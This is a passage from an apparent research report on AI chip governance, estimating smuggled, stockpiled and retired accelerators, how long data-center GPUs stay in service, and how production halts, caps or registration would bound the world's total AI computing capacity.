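In customs records, which are harder to inflate, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price per unit of computing capacity in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with it.

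It is unclear how many chips have been smuggled in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the United States had restricted the H20, another popular chip. Since then, US authorities have disrupted several large smuggling operations, and Washington has formally loosened export controls.

Even the low end of the range is large for an agreement that aims to stop individual projects. One Chinese vendor described an order for 2,000 chips. If those were H100s, they could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in under a week. Inspectors could have recorded all of these chips as they left the factory and still lost track of them at the first undeclared resale.

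### Stored dies and memory

Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two logic dies with stacks of HBM. According to Epoch AI, a 910C that was taken apart contained dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, parts that US export controls were meant to keep from Huawei. The company stockpiled and smuggled in large quantities of both during 2024 and 2025.

How many accelerators a store of parts can yield depends on whichever part runs out first:

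accelerators possible = the smaller of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Huawei runs out of memory before it runs out of logic dies. Epoch AI estimates that the Samsung HBM left over from the end of 2024, together with HBM smuggled in during 2025, could equip about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026. Those chips would also need 860,000 logic dies. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents by total processing performance. Most of these chips are from the newer 950 series, at about half an H100 each, which leaves roughly 345,000 H100-equivalents for the 910Cs.

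The estimate is uncertain because part of the memory arrived illegally, and Epoch AI had to infer how much Huawei had already used. The assumption that the leftover memory will go into 910Cs is better supported. Most of it is an older type that does not fit the newest Ascend chips, and the dismantled 910C shows that Huawei could use that type in the 910C.

Much of the original stockpile of foreign memory went into the 800,000 Ascend chips that Huawei made in 2025. If all of those chips used stockpiled memory, the full stockpile would have been enough for about 1.2 million accelerators over two years. In Epoch AI's model, the rest runs out in 2026.

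As supplies shrank, Huawei changed its designs. The Ascend 950 has logic dies of about 400 square millimeters instead of 665, probably because SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei increasingly relies on, loses a smaller share of small dies to defects. Half of the 2026 output is the 950PR, a version that appears to do without HBM. It has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth (the rate at which data reach the processor), so Huawei reserves it for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed. Domestic HBM would supply only about 240,000 chips of the other version, the 950DT, and smuggled HBM another 80,000.

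The stored parts delayed the full effect of the export controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce just under 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei relied only on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028.

Controls at fabrication plants apply when manufacturers make dies and memory, and controls on finished chips apply only after assembly, so parts stored between these stages can escape both. Inspectors who watched only the fabrication plants would miss the accelerators that Huawei later assembled from stored parts. If they watched only finished chips, they could count those accelerators but would not know how many more were coming.

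Packaging plants are the natural place to count chips made from stored dies and memory, because the parts are assembled there. For Huawei's chips, inspectors would need access to plants in China. A ban on further fabrication would also have to cover packaging, or manufacturers could keep turning stored parts into accelerators.

Ordinary production creates a much larger store of the same kind, because about 16 weeks pass between making a logic die and shipping the finished chip. If production reaches the 8.9 million H100-equivalents a quarter that the trend implies for the third quarter of 2026, about 11 million H100-equivalents of unfinished chips would be between those two steps. That is roughly thirty times the capacity of the 910Cs that Huawei could still assemble. If a control stopped only the logic lines, packaging plants could finish those chips over the following four months.

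### Retired and resold chips

An operator that replaces an accelerator can use it for lighter work, sell it, send it to a recycler or store it. In an interview for *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* (Vincent, 2026), Linda Li of the recycling company Re-Teck argues that operators should plan a chip's next use before they first install it, or they can end up with valuable but idle equipment. Her company profits from such planning. Idle equipment that still works belongs in an inventory of the existing stock.

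The number of retired chips is uncertain, but past sales suggest a rough ceiling. Chips sold before October 2023 total only about 1.0 million H100-equivalents (8-bit), and operators have probably retired few newer ones. Most of the older chips are probably still in use, since even A100s still rent for good prices. The retired chips that still function therefore likely total well under a million H100-equivalents.

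Repairs also take chips out of their racks. In its 2023 paper, CNAS roughly estimated that 5 percent of A100s fail each year under heavy use. It multiplied the manufacturer's stated failure rate by five because GPUs in an earlier supercomputer had failed about five times as often as specified. Applied to the 19.3 million chips sold by September 2025, the estimate would mean nearly a million removals a year. Data centers already have procedures for replacing faulty chips, and their maintenance records could link each removed chip to its replacement.

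Records of resale are scattered among sellers and buyers. CNAS warned in 2023 that the Commerce Department's export control bureau had no reliable way to know where exported chips were supposed to be. It proposed a central registry where owners would report any chip they resold, lost or destroyed. It also suggested that large exporters require buyers by contract to obtain any necessary license before reselling.

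A registry of chip owners would still need to record locations. Amazon reportedly plans to sell $8 billion worth of AI chips and lease them back (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back*). 龙 adds that the buyer would be a special-purpose company in which Amazon would own no shares. At $40,000 each, up to 200,000 chips would change owners while Amazon kept using them. In the same registry, a dealer's sale of a few dozen used GPUs would look minor by comparison, even if the chips went abroad and nobody reported where they ended up.

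Adding the sizes in the table would count some chips twice. Cumulative sales include undeployed, smuggled and retired chips, and a smuggled chip may also be undeployed for lack of power. Stored parts count toward sales only once they are assembled into finished chips and sold.

| Category | Estimated size | Production-point controls that miss it | Records that might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeployed chips | 4 to 8 million H100e (8-bit) at the end of 2025 | Any control that starts after the chips leave the factory | Purchase and delivery records, warehouse inventories, installation schedules |
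| Smuggled chips | 660,000 H100e (8-bit) through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million | Any control that starts after manufacture; counts of new chips, if nobody tracks them after sale | Customs records of both trading partners, manufacturers' site checks, court cases |
| Component stockpiles | Huawei's memory for about 430,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, or roughly 345,000 H100e (total processing performance) | Controls at logic and memory plants; controls on finished chips, until assembly | Sales records for dies and memory, packaging plants' intake records, dismantled chips |
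| Retired and resold chips | Probably well under 1 million H100e (8-bit) | Any control on new production | Maintenance logs, resale contracts, recyclers' records, a registry of transfers |

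## How long accelerators stay in service

Owners have so far kept data center accelerators in service for roughly six to eight years, judging by the few fleets old enough to have a full history. A cap on new chips would probably lead owners to keep them longer. Other estimates are much shorter, often one to three years, and part of the disagreement comes from confusing three kinds of lifetime.

A chip's physical life ends when it fails beyond repair. Its economic life ends when running it no longer pays, even if it still works. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner writes off the purchase price, which has no bearing on whether the chip can run. So only two of the three matter for retirement:

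service life = the shorter of physical life and economic life

### How often chips fail for good

One widely quoted failure rate, 9 percent a year, goes back to Meta's training run for its language model Llama 3. Meta used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. It traced 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Scaling those 220 faults up to a full year gives the familiar number:

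(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9 percent a year

This is how often GPU faults stopped the run, though many people have read it as how often GPUs fail permanently. All the chips in such a run work in step, so one fault can halt the whole run. The rate includes every interruption caused by a GPU fault, whether technicians then reboot the server or discard the chip, and it includes repeat faults in the same chip.

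On Delta, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, critical errors were far more common than chip replacements. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, and the operators replaced four chips, which would no longer start up. The H100s logged 1,821 errors, and the operators replaced two chips. Many of the errors were invalid memory accesses, which faulty software can cause, and a reset or reboot cleared many others.

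That works out to about 0.4 percent of A100s and 0.8 percent of H100s replaced per year. With so few replacements, chance could explain the difference. The A100 count is compatible with a true rate from 0.1 to 0.9 percent, and the H100 count with 0.1 to 3 percent. Both counts also leave out the testing phase, when errors were about ten times as frequent and the operators removed defective chips. An earlier analysis of 848 GPUs on Delta found serious memory errors in six, mostly during testing, so the early losses were probably small as well.

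Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip in the H100s as in the A100s. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100's larger memory (96 gigabytes against 40). Both models can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one, but the H100 has the same 512 spare rows as the A100 for more than twice the memory. If later chips continue this pattern, they could wear out sooner than Delta's A100s.

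Even at the pessimistic failure rates, many chips keep working for a long time. The table assumes that the same percentage of chips fails every year, and includes the 5 percent rate that CNAS guessed for heavily used A100s in 2023.

| Share lost per year | Source of the rate | Working after 3 years | After 6 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | A100s on Delta | 99% | 98% | 95% |
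| 0.8% | H100s on Delta | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| 5% | CNAS's guess | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 9% | Llama 3 faults, misread as deaths | 75% | 57% | 32% |

Assuming a constant failure rate is convenient but may be wrong for old chips. Machines often fail more as they age, and Delta's records are too short to show whether GPUs do. Two older supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee have longer records, though for earlier generations of chips.

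The Titan supercomputer ran for nearly seven years on 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* covers more than 100,000 chip-years of its operation and finds that reliability depended on how well the machine removed heat. *SSH-Net* (2026), a paper on predicting failures, uses a cleaned set of the same data with 19,319 GPUs. The first failure was an uncorrectable memory error for 3,093 of them and a loss of contact with the rest of the computer for 1,127. At least 78 percent had neither, and a failure did not necessarily end a chip's service.

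In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke examines survival curves for the GPUs in Titan's bottom cages, where cold air entered. Over 95 percent of them survived three years. After six years, more than 90 percent were still working in the lowest positions and more than 60 percent in the highest. He left out the upper cages to exclude the effects of poor cooling, so his figures overstate survival across the whole machine. Still, even 60 percent survival after six years means a loss of only about 8 percent a year.

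Titan's operators had to rework its GPUs three times to keep them in service that long, twice because of problems with the mechanical assembly and once because of the circuit boards. A fleet without access to such repairs might have had a much shorter life.

Its successor, Summit, had 27,648 V100s. Data Center Dynamics reported that Oak Ridge would retire the machine in November 2024 after almost six years. The laboratory had planned to shut it down at the start of that year but postponed because staff thought it could still be useful to scientists. Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory ever had to buy a second set of GPUs.

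### The claim that heavy use destroys chips in one to three years

BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats a popular claim that GPUs last one to three years under heavy use and five at most under lighter use. The claim comes from an anonymous AI architect at Google, quoted on social media by an anonymous technology investor. Goedecke traced the quote and thinks it probably came from a paid expert interview, where confident answers help experts get booked again. The architect was guessing ("I think the lifespan will be three years at most"), and the guess was not based on a count of failed chips.

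Delta provides a rough test of the claimed three-year lifespan. If its A100s had worn out evenly over three years, the operators would have replaced about 366 of them in 895 days, but they replaced four. The A100s were busy only 51 percent of the time on average, which could justify doubling the expected lifespan to six years, but that would still mean about 183 replacements.

Some evidence suggests that heavy workloads strain GPUs. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, a study of Summit, links uncorrectable memory errors to high power consumption, though not to higher temperatures. On Delta, staff noticed that demanding machine learning tests often triggered errors in one of the A100's control processors. Most errors of these kinds do not permanently disable the chip.

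There is less evidence from companies that run AI chips under heavy load. Google has claimed that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at "100% utilization." The head of AWS said in February 2026 that AWS had never retired an A100 server, although, as Goedecke concedes, a server can stay in service after its GPUs are replaced. Nvidia made A100s from 2020 to 2024, so the oldest were under six years old at the time and many were much younger. Neither company has published failure counts. The claim of one to three years looks wrong for the chips studied so far, but nobody outside the companies can yet rule out a higher failure rate among the latest, most power-hungry models.

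### When a working chip stops paying

Turning off a chip does not recover its purchase price, so the owner gains by running it as long as it earns more than it costs in electricity, space and upkeep. On this reasoning alone, a working chip could stay in use for a very long time.

What usually ends its economic life is a better chip that needs the same power. Goedecke cites a comparison in which Nvidia's B100 draws twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work. Suppose an old chip earns $1.00 an hour and costs $0.20 to run. A new one earns $5.00 and costs $0.40 to run, plus $2.00 an hour to cover its price. Two old chips fit within the power supply of one new chip:

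two old chips: 2 × ($1.00 − $0.20) = $1.60 an hour

one new chip: $5.00 − $0.40 − $2.00 = $2.60 an hour

If power is short, the owner should throw out the old chips. If there is power to spare, it pays to keep them and add the new one. Replacement also stops making sense when the new chip costs more than $3.00 an hour to buy. (The prices are invented.)

Goedecke thinks this is why Oak Ridge replaced Titan with Summit even though Titan could have kept running. Cloud companies have been slower to retire chips. Microsoft's Azure withdrew Nvidia's K80 and P100 in September 2023 and the V100 in September 2025, seven to nine years after each chip's launch.

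Dates like these overstate how long individual chips served, because owners keep installing a model for years after its launch. WhiteFiber, a company that rents out GPUs, points out that when xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center in 2024, it bought 100,000 H100s even though Nvidia had already released the faster H200. If a cloud company installed a V100 two years after launch and retired it in September 2025, the chip served about six years there, and another owner may have used it afterward.

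Owners still run A100s in 2026, even though power is scarce and new chips are waiting in warehouses for it. On the arithmetic above, they should be removing their old chips. A likely reason they don't is that a modern rack often cannot go where an old one stood. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Shivaram Rajgopal, 2026) notes that new chips may need new buildings, power and cooling. Removing A100s then frees electricity where owners have no better use for it.

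Demand also keeps old chips in service. In *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, Duprey (2026) reports that rents for certain older chips have been rising, according to Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data publishes daily GPU rental prices. Nvidia's finance chief said in August that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve" and that supply would stay tight at least until the end of its 2028 fiscal year. Nvidia benefits from saying this, but the rising rents support it. Duprey adds that Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older ones.

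A chip may stop being used to train frontier models (at a median of 3.9 years after release, according to Epoch AI) long before it leaves service. It can still run or adjust existing models, or train smaller ones.

### What write-off schedules measure

Accounting lives attract the most public argument, because they affect reported profits. A company that buys $1 billion of servers records an expense of $333 million a year if it spreads the cost over three years, and $167 million if it spreads it over six, as Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, calculates. The company has paid the same amount for the same machines either way. His summary of the latest annual reports gives these schedules:

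| Company | Write-off period for servers | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, but five for some servers and networking equipment | Cut that group from six to five in January 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Moved most servers to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five in January 2023 |

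On the same day, Amazon shortened its depreciation schedule and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon cited the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The change reduced Amazon's 2025 profit by $1.0 billion, while Meta's change raised its profit by $2.59 billion. Both companies run large numbers of accelerators, so it is unlikely that both changes measure how long such machines last.

SiliconANGLE also reports that the big cloud companies adopted the six-year norm before they began spending heavily on AI, with AWS lengthening its schedule first. They had ordinary servers in mind, which can move to less demanding work as they age.

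Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, began the current dispute in November 2025. He called stretching depreciation schedules a common form of fraud and estimated that the big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia releases new products every 12 to 18 months, and in his view each generation loses value faster than the schedules assume. A partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates similarly argues that the hardware is worthless in as little as three years (Tully, 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*).

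Fortune (2025) reported that the research firm Alpine Macro considers the fears overstated. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in November 2026 that better software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. The rise in rents also supports the companies' position, since a chip that will be nearly worthless in three years should not be getting more expensive to rent.

But the rents do not completely refute Burry. Duprey notes that Burry's complaint is about accounting lives and reported earnings, and that it is compatible with old GPUs keeping some commercial value. A chip can run for eight years and still lose most of its value in the first three. In that case, a company that depreciates the chip by the same amount every year reports too little expense early on, even if it predicted the retirement date correctly.

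Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia, reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data. He chose Meta because it does not rent computing power to outsiders and has disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals have. In his view, the fact that old chips still work does not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough.

Rajgopal distinguishes replacement value from value in use. Replacement value is what the same computing capability would cost today, and it falls quickly when new chips are much better. Value in use is what the business will earn from using the chip, and Rajgopal considers it the right basis for deciding whether to keep the chip running. Burry's argument is mostly about value lost to newer chips, but retirement depends on value in use, which managers estimate using forecasts that outsiders cannot see.

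A chip can stay in service after its cost has been fully written off, and from then on it adds no depreciation to the owner's expenses. An owner can also retire a chip early and write off the rest of its cost at once. US tax law allows a company to deduct the full price of such equipment in the year it enters service, so the same chip can have an accounting life of one year for tax and six years in reports to shareholders. IntuitionLabs also notes, in a report on used GPU prices, that the published depreciation schedules cover servers and networking equipment and are not estimates of how long a GPU lasts.

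Depreciation schedules give some indication of accelerators' service life, because accounting rules require companies to base them on how long they expect to use the equipment. Amazon shortened its schedule, which suggests that its managers expected to replace equipment sooner, but they were assuming a steady supply of better chips.

### Retirement when new chips are scarce

A production cap would cut off much of that supply, and a halt all of it. In the earlier example, the owner of the two old chips would have no new chip to replace them with, so the choice would be between $1.60 an hour and an empty rack. Computing power would probably also become more expensive, making chips near the end of their economic life profitable again. AWS was still running its A100s during the 2026 shortage, which is a mild version of this situation.

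Owners would also have more reason to repair chips. An operator may discard a GPU that needs a day of a specialist's time if replacements are plentiful, but almost any repair that works is worth paying for if there are none. If a limit on output allows for replacements on the assumption that chips last four years, and owners keep them for eight, part of the replacement quota would increase the total number of chips in service.

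But a cap could make the chips harder to maintain. A technician can't simply plug a new memory stack into a packaged GPU, so an operator would normally replace the whole unit once it has run out of spare memory rows. Both H100s that Delta's operators replaced had uncorrectable memory errors, and attempts to substitute spare rows had failed. If an agreement counted replacement units as new chips, owners would have to take replacements from other machines.

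Reusing parts from incomplete servers can keep more accelerators in service. If 2 percent of GPUs fail each year in eight-GPU servers, 90 percent of the GPUs still work after five years, but only about 45 percent of the servers have all eight working. By moving working GPUs out of incomplete servers, an operator could keep nearly all the surviving chips in full machines. Power supplies, fans and cables are ordinary goods that a cap on AI chips need not restrict.

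Problems that affect a whole accelerator model are harder to fix this way. Titan's GPUs went through three rounds of rework, and an operator would struggle to rework thousands of circuit boards without the manufacturer's help. If chip production were halted, the manufacturer might have shut down the lines and lost the staff needed for the rework.

Service life also depends on software support. Cui and colleagues credit driver updates with part of the improvement in hardware reliability from the A100 to the H100, so owners who lose access to updates may be left with faults that new drivers would have fixed. In 2025, Nvidia dropped the V100 from new versions of CUDA, its programming software, eight years after launching the chip. Older versions still work, but over time new AI programs may not run on them. Owners could write replacements for some of this software, and under a halt they would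 have a strong incentive to, because programmers would have no newer chips to write for.

Any estimate of how much this would shorten the chips' physical life is a guess. If the loss of support raised the failure rate of Delta's H100s fivefold, to about 4 percent a year, roughly 60 percent of the chips would still work after twelve years. Owners of smuggled chips in China keep buying them even though they already do without the manufacturer's official support.

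Scarcity would therefore probably keep chips in service longer on balance, unless an agreement deliberately denied owners parts and repairs. Even that restriction would take effect slowly at first, because most chips work for years without needing parts or repairs.

### Service lives for estimating retirements

Scher and colleagues remark that a chip typically lasts only a few years. If "a few" means three or four, that matches the time a chip spends training frontier models, but records of working fleets show service lives about twice as long. Factories still outlast chips, so Scher and colleagues' case for stricter controls on chipmaking equipment holds. However, their remark is a poor guide to how fast the existing stock would shrink under the treaty they propose, because the treaty would remove owners' main reason for retiring chips early.

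A reasonable range for the average service life runs from four to twelve years:

| Assumption | Average service life | Conditions under which it is plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 years | Better chips keep arriving and power stays scarce, or newer models fail far more often than older ones |
| Middle | 7 years | Owners behave as they did with Titan, Summit and the older cloud GPUs |
| High | 12 years | New chips are scarce, and owners can still get repairs and software |

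The low figure is hard to reconcile with a strict cap. For failures alone to remove half the chips within four years, about 16 percent would have to fail each year, roughly twenty times the replacement rate of H100s on Delta. The low figure is more useful for the years before a cap, when owners might replace chips quickly.

Seven years is the best-supported estimate, but it rests on a few cases involving chips that drew less power than current ones. The high estimate is an extrapolation. If 5 percent of chips were lost each year, as CNAS guessed, half would still work after 13 years, but neither Titan nor Summit ran for eight years, and a sharp rise in failures among older chips would lower the average service life. Under a cap strict enough to make new chips scarce, service life would most likely be between seven and twelve years.

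## How long production controls take to bound total compute

If factories stopped making AI chips and existing chips lasted seven to twelve years on average, the world would still have half its AI computing capacity five to eight years later. Capping production at the 2025 rate would let capacity grow several-fold before it leveled off. Merely requiring new chips to be registered would not limit total capacity, although registered chips could make up most of it within a year or two.

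### The stock and flow model

Next year's stock is this year's stock, plus the chips factories make during the year, minus the chips owners retire. The control sets production, but retirements depend on the size of the stock and perhaps on its age, so a model needs a rule for them.

The simplest rule is constant attrition, under which a working chip is equally likely to retire in any year, however old it is. If chips last L years on average, owners retire them at a rate of 1/L of the fleet per year. With S for the stock and P for yearly production:

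yearly change in S = P − S/L

The stock stops changing once retirements equal production, which happens at S = P × L. A country that makes 10 chips a year, each lasting six years on average, ends up with 60 of them whether it began with none or with 500. Its distance from 60 shrinks by the same proportion every year, which gives the stock after t years:

S(t) = P L + (S0 − P L) e^(−t/L)

Here S0 is the stock when the control starts, and e is about 2.718. The original gap between the stock and P × L shrinks to 37 percent of its size after L years and to 5 percent after 3L years.

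Alternatively, every chip might retire at exactly age L. The stock then consists of everything made in the last L years. If production is steady, the stock also settles at P × L, but its path there now depends on the age of the fleet. A young fleet loses almost nothing at first and later loses most of its chips within a short time.

Constant attrition fits accidental failures, which affect new and old chips alike. Retirement at a fixed age is a better model of planned replacement, such as Oak Ridge's decision to retire the Summit supercomputer all at once, and would also suit chips that wore out on a predictable schedule. A halt to production would remove most of the reasons for planned replacement, so constant attrition is probably the better model for the years after a halt. If failures become more common with age, the pattern of losses would fall between the two models.

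This worked example uses a service life of six years, the low end of what older fleets achieved. It also uses Epoch AI's estimates of a stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents (8-bit) at the end of 2025 and production of about 13 million during that year.

### If production stops

When P is zero, the formula reduces to S0 e^(−t/L). Half of the 20 million H100-equivalents would remain after 4.2 years (6 × ln 2), and a tenth after 13.8 years (6 × ln 10).

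Retirement at a fixed age gives a very different curve because most of the stock is new. The stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of its capacity was less than a year old in December. If every chip retired at six years old, all the chips made in 2025 would still be working five years after the halt, and all would retire during the next year. The table assumes that the stock also tripled in each earlier year.

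| Years after the halt | Left under constant attrition (H100e) | Left if all chips retire at six (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.3 million | 19.8 million |
| 4 | 10.3 million | 17.8 million |
| 5 | 8.7 million | 13.3 million |
| 6 | 7.4 million | None |
| 14 | 1.9 million | None |

A compromise between the two rules is to spread retirement ages evenly from three to nine years. Half the capacity then remains after about five years, a tenth after a little under eight, and none after nine.

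Whichever rule is right, more than half the capacity would still exist four years after chip production stopped. The rules differ most on how long the last tenth would survive. It could disappear in the sixth year or last well into the second decade.

Running capacity would start to decline later than the total stock, because owners would still be installing chips from the backlog. If 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running on the day production stopped, and owners installed the backlog soon afterward, running capacity would take 1.3 to 3.1 years to fall below its starting level.

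The sales trend implies a stock of about 42 million H100-equivalents in September 2026. The percentages stay the same from that starting point, but retirements would take about 4.5 years to bring the stock back to 20 million. Waiting nine months to stop production would therefore add about 4.5 years to the time needed to reach any given level.

The same trade-off holds for other delays. If the stock grows G-fold a year, each month of delay adds this many months to the wait:

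months added per month of delay = L × ln G

With a six-year service life and growth of 2.6-fold a year (the rate Li reported for computing capacity), the result is nearly six months, because the fleet grows much faster than it wears out.

If a halt covered only the logic lines, the roughly 11 million H100-equivalents of unfinished chips would add another 1.4 years to the wait.

### If governments cap output

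A cap at 13 million H100-equivalents a year would hold production at its 2025 level. Multiplying that rate by an average service life of six years gives a ceiling of 78 million on the total stock, nearly four times the starting stock. The stock would double in two and a half years, reach 53 million after five years and 67 million after ten, and then slowly approach the ceiling. If all chips retired at exactly six years, the stock would reach the ceiling in six years.

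The cap would still make a large difference. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year without one, it would reach 125 million H100-equivalents after two years, compared with 36 million under the cap. But a government that freezes production at the current rate should not expect to freeze computing capacity. The eventual increase follows from the stock-to-production ratio:

final stock ÷ starting stock = service life ÷ stock-to-production ratio

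At the end of 2025, the stock of AI accelerators equaled about 1.5 years of production at that year's pace. With a service life of six years, the stock would keep growing even if production never increased again, and would level off only when it equaled six years of production, about four times its end-of-2025 size.

The ceiling depends on the permitted output and the service life, not on the starting stock. A cap of 13 million H100-equivalents a year would lead to a stock of 78 million whether it began in December 2025 or September 2026. Negotiators might well set the cap at the rate of production when they sign. Factories made about 26 million H100-equivalents in the four quarters before September 2026, and a cap at that rate would lead to 156 million, or 3.7 times the starting stock of 42 million. A cap at the latest quarter's pace would lead to about 214 million.

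The later an agreement was signed, the higher the ceiling would be. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expected factories to make 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027, measured by total processing performance. Capping production at that level would eventually permit a total stock of 360 million.

If chips last six years, holding the stock at 20 million H100-equivalents would require output to fall to 3.3 million a year, about a quarter of the 2025 level. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits a replacement-level limit of roughly this kind. If regulators assumed a service life of four years, they would allow 5 million a year. If owners then kept their chips for twelve years, the stock would climb to 60 million, three times its intended size.

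A replacement quota has a second problem because the existing chips are fairly new. If chips retire at a fixed age, very few would need replacing in the first years, but factories would still make 3.3 million H100-equivalents a year. The stock would rise to about 31 million in the fifth year before returning to 20 million. Regulators could avoid both problems by allowing a new chip only when an owner proved that an old one had left service.

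Whether a cap limits computing capacity, silicon area or the number of chips matters more each year. Dean projected that the performance of a given area of chip would improve 1.35-fold a year, in line with a historical trend from Epoch AI. If this trend continued, the stock would reach about 120 million H100-equivalents after five years under a cap on silicon area, compared with 53 million under a cap on capacity. The stock would also never level off under the area cap, because each year's chips would be better than the last. A cap on the number of chips would have the same problem, and designers could also make each chip larger.

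### If governments only register new chips

If governments recorded every new chip without limiting production, and the stock kept tripling each year as it did in 2025, it would grow from 20 million H100-equivalents to 60 million after one year, 180 million after two and 540 million after three. Unregistered chips could never exceed the original 20 million, so they would make up at most a third of the total after one year, a ninth after two and 4 percent after three. The coverage share, the fraction of working capacity on the register, would therefore be at least 96 percent after three years, and retirements of old chips would raise it further.

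Three more years of tripling are unlikely. Dean assumed that data centers would need 550 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027. At that rate, 540 million H100-equivalents would draw almost 300 gigawatts, nearly five times his forecast for all AI data centers that year. The stock's growth has slowed to about 2.6-fold a year. If it settles at 2.5-fold, the upper limits on the unregistered share become 40 percent after one year, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three.

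Dean expected a wafer shortage to limit growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, down from 1.65-fold. With improvements in the chips, the computing capacity produced each year would still grow about 1.7-fold annually. If the stock grew at that rate, unregistered chips could make up 21 percent of it after three years.

These percentages also depend on which kind of capacity is measured. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by Li's measure. If that growth continued, the old chips' share would fall to 22 percent after one year and 5 percent after two, even if they all kept working. For 8-bit computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold, the shares would be 38 and 15 percent.

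Starting from the September 2026 stock leaves the percentages at any given growth rate unchanged, but the unregistered amount is 42 million H100-equivalents. After three years of constant attrition, about 25 million would remain, more than the world stock at the end of 2025.

### Share and absolute amount

Fast production growth reduces unregistered chips' share of the total stock but doesn't remove any of them. A production cap slows this decline, so their share stays high for years. The table assumes a starting stock of 20 million H100-equivalents and constant attrition with a six-year service life.

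| Years after the control starts | Unregistered capacity (H100e) | Share if the stock triples yearly | Share under a cap of 13 million a year | Share under a cap of 3.3 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9 million | 28% | 59% | 85% |
| 2 | 14.3 million | 8% | 39% | 72% |
| 3 | 12.1 million | 2% | 28% | 61% |

The unregistered share takes almost twelve years to fall to 4 percent under the cap of 13 million, and more than nineteen years under the replacement-level cap. After a complete halt, it stays at 100 percent until the last old chip is out of use. A halt is the strictest control, but it therefore leaves inspectors with the least complete register unless they count the existing chips separately.

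Service life would probably vary between policies, although the table assumes it is the same under all of them. If better chips keep arriving, owners may retire old ones after four years on average, which would leave 9.4 million H100-equivalents unregistered after three years. If a cap leads owners to keep chips for twelve years, 15.6 million would remain unregistered. Growth in chip production might therefore also reduce the absolute amount of unregistered compute somewhat, but it would enormously increase registered capacity. Li and Bye (2026) estimated in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over the following two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable models at the time.

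The smaller the old chips' share of the total, the less an error in counting them affects an estimate of the total. Suppose inspectors' estimate of the old chips is off by 20 percent, or 2.4 million H100-equivalents, after three years. That error is under half a percent of the total if the stock has tripled every year, and about 6 percent under the cap of 13 million. Registration alone would soon be enough for a good estimate of the total.

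The share also matters to governments that mainly want approved projects to stay ahead of secret ones, as in Aarne and Petrie's case for hardware devices on new chips. For these governments, a cap makes the old chips more of a threat. Registered capacity would exceed unregistered capacity by only 2.5 to 1 under the cap, compared with about 44 to 1 after three years of tripling.

A government that wants to limit total computing power needs to know the sum of old and new chips, which depends on the permitted output and how long chips stay in service. Neither measure of unregistered chips is enough for this.

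Whether a group can carry out a single forbidden project depends on how much compute it has, not on its share of the world's total. Once it has assembled the necessary hardware, neither a production cap nor additional purchases by honest companies will affect its ability to run the project.

### Effective compute

Chips also become more useful as algorithms improve. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying computing capacity by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some starting date. If better training methods reach the same result with half the computation, the same fleet has twice the effective compute.

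Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of this improvement. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and related each model's capability C to the computation F used to train it:

C = k ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability increases with computation. It was estimated within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The remainder, b, measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, and the average k was 0.168. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

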